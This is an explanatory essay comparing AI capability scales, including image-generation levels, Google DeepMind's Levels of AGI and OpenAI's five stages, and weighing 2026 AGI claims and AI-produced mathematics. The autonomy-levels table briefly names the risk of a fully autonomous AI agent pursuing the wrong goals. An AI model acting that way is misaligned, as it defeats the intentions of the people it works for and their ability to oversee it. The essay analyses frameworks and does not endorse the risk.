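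Most of these cases show a single output from one of the two systems, so they show that a failure can happen but not how often. Benchmarks measure how often models succeed or fail. On GenExam, where models draw pictures to answer exam questions in ten subjects, the best closed model scored 72.7% under strict marking, and open-source models scored below 5%. These rates also depend on the judge, which is often another AI model. Such judges' scores typically correlate with human judgments at only about 0.57 to 0.75, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

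Wu and colleagues place two closed systems, Nano Banana and GPT-Image-2, at level 4, and open systems that generate each image in a single pass at level 3 or below. They call the level 4 placements speculative because neither company has published its system's design. They infer from the systems' behaviour that both use a planner and a checker.

OpenAI's safety document *ChatGPT Images 2.0* (21 April 2026) describes a "thinking mode" that adds reasoning, tool use and live web search to image generation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates* reports that the product, which runs on GPT-Image-2, can make up to eight consistent images from one prompt. These features fit level 4, but they don't show that the system inspects its own drafts and decides when to stop, which the definition also requires.

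A more serious problem with the placement is that GPT-Image-2 failed the metro map, a level 2 test, even though Wu and colleagues say that each level includes the abilities of the levels below it. Their definitions mostly describe how a system is organised, while their tests measure what it produces. The best image system of 2026 is probably at level 4 in its organisation, but its output is much less consistent. It succeeds at some level 4 tasks and makes basic layout errors that a careful person would catch.

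### One product manual on all three scales

Suppose a coffee grinder maker wants an illustrated manual on its website. The firm needs instructions, a web page that guides customers through cleaning the grinder, and pictures of each step. The table shows what it would get at each level.

| Level | Instructions | Code for the web page | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technical writer's own text | A developer's own code | The scale starts at 1 |
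| 1 | A help menu that displays passages the writer prepared | Lines that the AI finishes as the developer types | A handsome grinder, but a different model |
| 2 | The writer's templates, with part names filled in by software | A step-by-step viewer, all of which the developer reads | The right grinder, based on one reference photograph |
| 3 | AI drafts from which the writer chooses | A finished, tested page for the developer to review | The same grinder with the right brush and screws at every step, from several photographs |
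| 4 | Unsupervised answers to customers' questions about the grinder | A working page whose code nobody reads | Drawings that the system has compared with the parts list and redrawn where they were wrong |
| 5 | Unsupervised answers about the grinder or anything else | A page that the AI decided the firm needed | A correct picture of what happens if a customer fits the grinding disc upside down |

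In the first two columns, the levels mainly show how the firm divides work between its staff and the AI. The level 4 chatbot would stay at level 4 even if it wrongly told a customer to rinse the motor under the tap. In the column for pictures, the levels show what the system can get right, so its level doesn't change if an illustrator insists on approving every drawing.

The two kinds of scale overlap. Sourcegraph's level 4 requires harder work as well as less checking, so it depends partly on competence. Level 4 for images requires the system to choose its own steps, so it depends partly on autonomy. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), a survey of ways to evaluate AI assistants, recommends considering both the quality of the result and the amount of human labour. For the grinder manual, the firm would need to know how many of the instructions are correct and how many its staff had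 to fix.

The firm could move its instructions from level 3 to level 4 in a day by letting the chatbot answer customers directly, but to move its pictures from level 2 to level 3, it would first need a system that can work from several photographs at once.

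## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Levels of AGI covers every kind of task that doesn't need a body, whereas the scales for text, code and pictures each cover one kind of work. Morris and colleagues first published it in 2023 and presented it at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024. It rates a system on performance and generality together and covers autonomy in a separate table.

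### Six principles

Morris and colleagues began with nine earlier accounts of AGI or similar concepts and drew six principles from their strengths and weaknesses.

The first principle of Google DeepMind's framework is to judge a system by what it can do rather than how it does it. An AGI doesn't have to think like a person or be conscious, which makes the definition easier to apply because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in machines.

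The second principle is to require both generality and performance. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models such as GPT-4 were already AGI because they could handle so many topics, tasks and languages. Morris and colleagues reply that breadth isn't enough if a model's code and mathematics are unreliable.

Under the third principle, only non-physical tasks are essential for AGI, though a robot body would make a system more general. An AGI must also have metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help.

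The fourth principle bases levels on capability instead of use. The fifth is that tests should resemble work people value, whether that value is economic, artistic or social. This may mean replacing tests that a computer can mark with open-ended tasks that people have to judge.

The last principle is to describe a path to AGI with several levels, each with its own tests and risks, instead of a single endpoint. This puts rival definitions on the same scale. What Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call AGI is level 1, and what many other researchers mean by it is level 2. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues match to level 4.

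### The levels and their examples

The examples below come from the 2024 version of the paper.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early program that followed simple rules | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
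| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None; this would be artificial superintelligence |

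The framework classifies each system as either narrow or general. A narrow system has a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one has to handle a wide range of tasks and learn new ones. AlphaFold is at level 5 because it predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence better than the world's top scientists. It does nothing else, so its higher level doesn't make it more capable overall than ChatGPT, which is at level 1.

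Morris and colleagues call these placements approximate, and DALL-E 2 shows how rough they can be. They put it at level 3 because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but not at level 4 because it gives hands the wrong number of fingers and garbles text. However, their baseline for levels 2 to 4 is adults who have the relevant skill, not most people. Compared with people who draw well, a system that makes these errors might not reach the 90th percentile that level 3 requires.

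"Levels of AGI" adds that DALL-E 2 may be only level 2 in practice, because most users don't know how to write the prompts that produce its best pictures. This is in tension with the paper's fourth principle, since a clumsy interface makes a system harder to use without changing its underlying capability. The paper uses the example to argue for testing systems in conditions close to real use.

### Rating an assistant on ten tasks

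A general system's rating is the level it reaches or exceeds on most cognitive tasks.

| Task | First version | Upgraded version |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a report | Expert | Expert |
| Translate a letter | Expert | Expert |
| Write a short program | Expert | Expert |
| Write a short essay | Competent | Expert |
| Solve a geometry problem | Emerging | Expert |
| Check the facts in a news story | Emerging | Expert |
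| Plan a house move | Emerging | Competent |
| Settle a quarrel between flatmates | Emerging | Competent |
| Learn a new card game from its rules | Emerging | Emerging |
| Recognise when to ask for help | Emerging | Emerging |

The first version is an Emerging AGI because it is Competent or better on only four of ten tasks. Its three Expert results don't make up for the six that are below Competent.

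The upgraded version is harder to rate, because the answer depends on how many tasks count as "most".

| Share of tasks required | First version | Upgraded version |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | Emerging | Expert |
| 80% | Emerging | Competent |
| 90% | Emerging | Emerging |

Morris and colleagues decline to set the share of tasks a system must pass. They say a system that passes the majority of a suitable benchmark at some level can be assumed to have that level of generality. They also expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They mention 90% only as an example. The upgraded assistant passes 60% of the tasks at Expert level, which is a majority but hard to call a very high percentage.

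"Levels of AGI" is stricter about ruling a system out. It says that to show a system is not an AGI at a given level, one only has to identify tasks that people can typically do but the system can't do adequately. Taken literally, this would let the card game and the failure to ask for help outweigh eight good results.

"Levels of AGI" also leaves open whether some tasks should be compulsory, and suggests metacognitive ones as candidates. The upgraded assistant's two remaining weaknesses are both metacognitive, so if those tasks were compulsory, it would be an Emerging AGI even under the more-than-half rule.

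This affects dates as well as ratings. If the developer takes another year to fix the last two tasks, people who require 80% will date the arrival of Competent AGI a year earlier than people who require 90%.

### The rating of September 2023

Morris and colleagues had no such benchmark and didn't propose one, so their September 2023 rating of real models is a judgement rather than a test result. They wanted a "living benchmark" that would gain new tasks over time. Google DeepMind's separate cognitive framework, from 2026, addresses which abilities to test.

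Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple programs, but Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and those that depend on getting facts right. That made them Emerging AGI overall, like the first version of the assistant. The 2024 text keeps this rating and adds Google's Gemini, announced in December 2023, to the examples of Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues also suggested that developers publish each new model's mix of levels, because a single overall level doesn't show it.

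Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, still lists frontier language models as "Emerging", but this repeats the framework's 2023 rating without reassessing it. Models have changed a great deal since then. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 98% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Mathematics was one of the two weaknesses that Morris and colleagues named, so applying the old rating to 2026 models requires checking the tasks again.

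Morris and colleagues warn that progress may be nonlinear, so level 2 could be close even after three years at level 1. They also worry that levels could arrive faster than regulators and diplomats can respond. Their concern is that the first country with artificial superintelligence might gain a large military advantage.

### How capability unlocks autonomy

The second table in the framework lists six levels of autonomy. They describe the working relationship between a person and an AI, and each has its own risks.

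| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | AI that makes it likely | Example of a risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None | No new risk |
| 1, AI as a Tool | The person controls the task and hands over routine parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI | People lose skills |
| 2, AI as a Consultant | The AI does substantial work when a person calls on it | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | People trust it too much |
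| 3, AI as a Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Training against a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | People treat it as human |
| 4, AI as an Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does sub-tasks | Scientific discovery | Expert AGI | Mass job losses |
| 5, AI as an Agent | The AI works alone | A personal assistant | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence | The AI pursues the wrong goals |

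A level of AI "unlocks" a level of autonomy when people could successfully use AI with that much autonomy. Morris and colleagues distinguish between what is possible and what is likely. For example, they think Emerging AGI makes it possible for an AI to work as a collaborator, and Competent AGI makes it likely. These are predictions, and people still choose how much autonomy to give the AI.

A narrow system generally has to perform better than a general one to unlock the same autonomy. For example, an AI is likely to work as a consultant if it is Expert at one task or Emerging across a wide range of them. A general system can qualify at a lower overall level because its abilities are uneven. The first version of the ten-task assistant is only Emerging overall, but it summarises reports at Expert level, so a user can rely on it for summaries.

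Self-driving cars belong in the narrow column. Morris and colleagues say that a car at level 5 of SAE's driving scale would likely be a level 4 or 5 narrow AI, which means it would drive better than at least 99% of skilled drivers. But SAE only requires a level 5 car to drive wherever a typically skilled driver could. A car that did this only as well as the median driver would be level 2, Competent, on DeepMind's scale. Morris and colleagues may be assuming that nobody would put a merely average self-driving car on every road. They note that even if excellent self-driving cars were widely available, people would have reasons to drive a car with no automation, such as teaching a learner, taking a driving test or enjoying themselves.

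One can't infer an AI's capability from its autonomy. The 2024 table lists autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked". Two years later, OpenAI showed Astra booking a tennis court and searching for food while it formatted a legal contract. That doesn't make Astra a Virtuoso AGI, since a company can give an AI a task before the AI can do it well. Autonomy level 5 also depends on the AI doing what people want without constant supervision and consulting them when appropriate, which a demonstration video can't establish.

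### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Days earlier, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

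OpenAI itself made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes. A formal declaration would once have had commercial consequences. Under terms announced in October 2025, Microsoft kept certain exclusive rights until OpenAI declared AGI and an independent panel verified it, according to Aguilera Briones. In April 2026 the two companies made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. Brockman said at the briefing that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

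Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". His post also mentioned the roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra and 400,000 more to come. ASCII.jp's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026) reproduces the post and Brockman's reply that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". It was Huang's second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents.

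The claim that "AGI has arrived" can't be checked against Morris and colleagues' scale until someone specifies which level it refers to. If it means Emerging AGI, it was already true in 2023. If it means AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, Astra would have to be at level 4, matching or beating 99% of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks. The most natural reading is level 2, Competent AGI, which is closest to what researchers have usually meant by the term.

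Astra's published scores don't show whether it is at level 2. Business Standard lists 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating workflows with several steps. These scores don't show how Astra ranks against people. Its AutomationBench score would make it Competent at that test if the median skilled office worker scored 35%, but Emerging if that worker scored 80%. The three benchmarks also overlap heavily, since they all involve office or computer work, and they are weak evidence of how well Astra can settle quarrels or judge a poem.

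Some evidence bears on the metacognitive condition. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests systems on unfamiliar games without instructions, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of levels, though only with a harness that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, said this was not proof of AGI because the games, unlike the real world, are closed and rule-bound. Morris and colleagues' fifth principle supports that objection. OpenAI also says Astra asks questions when a missing detail could materially change the result. If independent testers confirmed this across many kinds of work, it would be good evidence that Astra knows when to ask for help.

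These results fall much further short of Level 4. Astra may be at or near that level compared with people who write exploits or solve hard mathematics problems, but Level 4 AGI would have to perform that well on most cognitive tasks, not just in a few technical fields. Brockman's personal view is therefore easier to defend if he means Competent AGI than if he means AGI as his company's charter defines it.

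### The denials

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and longtime critic of claims about language models, fairly criticized Huang's post for offering neither evidence nor a definition of AGI. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that Marcus also offered his own ten-point definition and said that Astra met only one or two of the points.

A system that fails such a list may still reach level 2. Morris and colleagues examined an earlier set of five tasks that Marcus proposed in 2022, which included understanding a film, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Cooking is a physical task, so a system could fail it and still count as an AGI on their scale. The median programmer may also be unable to write a bug-free program of that length.

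Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis gave more specific reasons for doubt in February 2026, before Astra. He said that models could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still slip on elementary sums if the question is worded in a certain way. Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that a truly general system "shouldn't have that kind of jaggedness". His own company's scale allows some jaggedness, since a Competent AGI may be superhuman at some tasks and can fall short at others, provided it is good enough at most of them.

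His complaint about learning is harder to dismiss. Developers train a model and then release it "kind of frozen", as he put it in Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), so it doesn't keep learning from experience. Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite for generality, but they don't specify how long a system has to retain what it learns. It's therefore unclear whether a frozen model meets the condition if it learns a card game from its rules and plays well for an hour, but has to start again the next day.

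Hassabis has also proposed a test in which a system is given only scientific knowledge from before 1901 and must derive what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. Almost no physicist could do that, so it is a test for level 4 or 5. A system could fail it and still be a Competent or even an Expert AGI.

Hassabis has nonetheless shortened his forecast. In February he expected AGI in five to eight years. By late October he expected it in two to three years, according to 程 (2026) in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. His forecast and Brockman's now differ by a few years, but they define AGI differently, and both could be right on Morris and colleagues' scale.

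### Who picks the tasks

A developer can make a system look more general by choosing what to test. The first version of the ten-task assistant was Emerging under every rule when all ten tasks counted. If the developer reports only the four tasks it does well, three of the four results are at Expert level. The assistant then rates as an Expert AGI if more than half the tasks must reach a level, and as a Competent AGI if 90% must.

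Aguilera Briones objects that people who call AI AGI because it outperforms humans at many cognitive tasks leave the list of tasks open, so they can fill it in after seeing the results. One such claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many tasks. Aguilera Briones tested this claim against five families of definition to show how much depends on the definition. Only definitions based on superior performance at chosen tasks could support it. Definitions based on a full profile of human abilities, or on how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks, did not. The claim could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and current systems still rated Emerging under Levels of AGI.

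Those verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so they don't apply to Astra. Aguilera Briones also worked alone in choosing the definitions, grading them and writing the claim, and acknowledges that other people might grade them differently. The point about choosing tasks doesn't depend on the grades, because it follows from the arithmetic in the ten-task example.

Aguilera Briones gives a fair account of the practical case for claiming that AGI has arrived. If a system does expert work across most of what people are paid to do, refusing to call it AGI because it fails contrived puzzles or forgets yesterday's conversation seems pedantic. Critics can also shift the standard by choosing tasks so hard that no system will pass for years. Aguilera Briones answers that this is an argument about which definition should apply, and that people who profit from the answer should make that argument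 openly.

The reply is persuasive for an employer, who only needs to know whether the AI can do the jobs in her firm. It is weaker as a defence of the word "general", because a careful choice of office benchmarks can make the AI's use in paid work look wider than it is. It is also an argument against sceptics who rely on a single hard test, including Hassabis with his Einstein test.

The objection still partly applies to Levels of AGI. Aguilera Briones gives it the top mark for generality because breadth is one of its two dimensions, but a lower mark for how easily it could be turned into a test. The top mark looks generous, because Aguilera Briones's criterion requires a set of domains fixed before anyone sees a system's results, and Morris and colleagues never fixed one. Anyone who applies their scale has to choose the tasks, and Google DeepMind, which wrote the scale, also sells models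 that would be rated on it.

The best protection "Levels of AGI" offers against gaming is a living benchmark, which would require a system to pass new tasks that testers add as well as those already published. A developer can train a model on published tasks or quote only its best results, but it can't prepare for tasks that nobody has written yet.

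## OpenAI's five stages, from chatbots to organizations

OpenAI executives presented the company's own scale for tracking progress towards AGI at an all-hands meeting on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later. Google DeepMind's levels are based on how a system compares with a percentile of skilled people, while OpenAI's five stages are based on kinds of work: holding a conversation, solving problems, taking actions, inventing things and running an organisation.

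### Two versions of the definitions

Bloomberg reproduced an OpenAI document that defines each stage in a few words, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists those definitions. Bloomberg's accompanying article, *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*, gives stricter conditions for three of the stages.

| Stage | OpenAI's document | Bloomberg's article |
|---|---|---|
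| 1, Chatbots | AI with conversational language | The same |
| 2, Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3, Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days taking actions for a user |
| 4, Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
| 5, Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

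An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg about the meeting and the stages. Bloomberg doesn't attribute the doctorate standard or the several days of work to anyone, so these could be the spokesperson's words or Bloomberg's summary of something else.

The differences can change a system's stage. A program that books a restaurant table reaches stage 3 in the document because it takes an action, but Bloomberg's version requires it to keep working for days. A model that suggests experiments to a chemist aids in invention, but Bloomberg's version requires it to produce the innovation itself.

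When Altman described the stages in public that September, two reporters gave different accounts of stage 4. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) describes it as AI that can "help discover new information", while McKay's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path* (2024) describes it as AI capable of new scientific discoveries.

OpenAI appears never to have published a test for any stage. In 2024 it considered the scale a work in progress and planned to collect feedback from employees, investors and its board. In practice, claims that OpenAI has reached a stage rest on statements by its executives.

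### From chatbots to agents

At the July 2024 meeting, executives told staff that OpenAI was at stage 1 and close to reaching stage 2. They also demonstrated a research project using GPT-4. A person familiar with the discussion told Bloomberg that OpenAI thought the project showed some new skills that reached the level of human-like reasoning, a claim nobody outside the company could check.

OpenAI released a public preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, Metz (2024) reported in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*. Six days later, Altman said at an event held by the phone company T-Mobile that o1 was taking OpenAI from stage 1 to the beginning of stage 2. He compared o1 to GPT-2, which much better models soon replaced. Moving from stage 1 to stage 2 "took a while", he said, but stage 2 "enables level three relatively quickly".

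OpenAI's first widely noticed agent product, Operator, came out on 23 January 2025. It clicked and typed in its own web browser to fill in forms or order groceries, and handed control back to the user for passwords and payments. Deep research, which searched the web and wrote reports, followed in February, and ChatGPT agent combined the two in July. All three took actions, so they meet the definition in OpenAI's document, but they worked for minutes at a time rather than days.

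In 2024 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, expected reliable agents only with GPT-6, two generations later, according to The Decoder. GPT-6 Astra arrived in September 2026, but its AutomationBench score doesn't suggest that firms can rely on it to do office work unsupervised. In November, Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that many AI models were still poor at basic office tasks.

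Altman came close to claiming stage 4 just before Astra's release. Axios (2026) reported that he told selected customers at a preview that he expected it to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters". He called this "very AGI-like" but didn't mention the stages. He was also predicting the abilities of a product his company was about to sell.

OpenAI does not seem to have claimed stage 5. According to TechRadar, its stated aims in 2026 were an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy and a personal AGI for everyone. The automated researcher is close to stage 4. In October 2025, OpenAI had already set target dates for a research "intern" and a full researcher.

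Others still use the scale. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, considers stages 1 and 2 mainstream, stage 3 under way, and stages 4 and 5 still ahead. Parekh is an independent writer, but the commentary appears beside OpenAI's own chart, so readers could mistake it for the company's position.

### Early attempts at new mathematics

Mathematics offers the best evidence on stage 4, because experts can say whether a problem was open and whether the proof is right. They can also write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

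OpenAI's first claim of this kind was wrong. In October 2025 one of its managers, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on the site only meant he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Finding those papers is useful to a mathematician and might count as aiding invention, but GPT-5 hadn't discovered any new solutions.

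A better candidate came two months later from outside the company, when the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem in algebraic geometry without human help, using techniques from another part of the field. The result had not yet been peer reviewed when The Decoder published *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. In February 2026 OpenAI published *Our First Proof submissions*, its attempts at a set of ten research-level problems called First Proof. The experts who set the problems already had solutions, so First Proof tested whether a model could prove research-level results, not whether it could find something nobody knew.

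In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By August it listed five papers by other researchers that followed from the work. On its page *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI presented ten more results, on subjects from sphere packing to quantum games, and credited the mathematical arguments to an internal version of Astra. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote a Lean version of each proof. Finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charged for an existing model.

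Experts then spent several days reading the nearly 250 pages. They told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. OpenAI had initially said that no one had advanced the main result on these problems for at least a decade. The borrowing makes it harder to tell how much the model invented, though mathematicians often build on each other's work and borrowed ideas don't make a theorem false.

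### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had proved that such a breakdown can happen.

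According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, OpenAI began the work on 1 September after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then set roughly 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and had a proof after 88 hours. Another model took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean.

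The 88-hour run is also relevant to stage 3, because it is more than three and a half days of continuous work. However, OpenAI chose the task and supplied the computing power, and a computer could check the answer. A customer who wants an agent to organise a conference over several days has none of these advantages.

Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

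Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out that Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement is the famous problem. It also calls OpenAI's result a "forced" version of Navier–Stokes, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The result could still qualify for the prize, because the Clay Institute's official description also accepts a breakdown under a suitably smooth force. The institute had not accepted the proof when OpenAI announced it, and OpenAI said it would not claim the money.

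Credit is also disputed. Alpöge and Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI accepts that the two researchers were the first to solve their own problem, on the forced Euler equations. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at the Swiss university EPFL, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to fall. The agents therefore finished something that people were already close to, but doing so in less than four days is still a considerable achievement.

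### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. That is about one family for every eleven problems, but the model's success rate could be higher or lower, because OpenAI left out results it considered minor and some of the published proofs may be wrong.

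The claims include an answer to a 1940s question about operator algebras and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. OpenAI called the collection raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported. Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts are weak evidence of the error rate because specialists had only begun to read the rest.

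Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, but Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he had seen cited other people's work better.

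Some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. They suggested that the model had generated these questions itself. OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the case for stage 4 is stronger, because finding a question worth asking is a large part of research.

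The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, and no outside body appears to have certified the whole collection. Reviewers still have to read the arguments for results without Lean proofs, but for the rest they mostly need to check that each formal statement matches the intended problem.

A result from Anthropic shows how much faster this can go. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with an internal version of the company's Claude model. Two organisations from the Lean community certified the statement and the proof a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They could do this quickly because Lean's public library already contained a statement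 of the hypothesis to compare with his.

One of the 722 manuscripts contains OpenAI's claimed proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The Riemann Hypothesis implies this result, so the Riemann proof also establishes it, even if OpenAI's own proof is unsound.

A mathematician working with Claude steered the project towards a promising approach. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics, and that the Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award him the prize. The episode fits "aid in invention". It makes OpenAI's results less likely to be a fluke or a product of its publicity, though it doesn't show that an OpenAI system is at stage 4.

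OpenAI reached stage 4 no later than 2026 by the wording in its own document, since other mathematicians were already building on a model's work that summer. The best of the mathematics also fits Bloomberg's stricter version. The case is weaker because it comes from one field, where AI can easily try thousands of arguments and a computer can reject the bad ones. When a model proposes a new drug or battery, somebody has to make and test it.

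### Objections to the stages

Stage 2 is about skill, stage 3 is about autonomy, and stage 5 is about the amount of work a system can do, so it's unclear what a system has more of at stage 5 than at stage 2. The best reply is that the stages are milestones in a plan, and each makes the next easier to reach. Altman made this argument when he said that reasoning models would soon lead to agents. The Navier–Stokes project supports it, since OpenAI used many agents to produce a new proof. But milestones can help one another and still arrive out of order. Ten thousand agents exchanging millions of messages already look a little like an organisation, even though nobody would trust them to run a real one, such as a supermarket.

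An agent also doesn't need to reason like someone with a doctorate. People without doctorates run shops and taxi companies, and a simple program can pay a bill on time. The counterargument is that long tasks require reliability. If a task has 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes about 90%. Better reasoning can help an agent avoid or notice mistakes even when every step is easy. That is a good reason to expect reasoning models to make better agents, but not to make doctorate-level reasoning a condition for stage 3. Some systems can prove new theorems but still fail at office work, which suggests that stage 4 can come before reliable stage 3.

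The upper stages may describe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A stage 5 system could do the work of a large company, which no individual can. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, complained that neither AGI nor superintelligence appears on the scale. The Decoder equates AGI, as OpenAI's charter defines it, with stage 5, but OpenAI's document doesn't.

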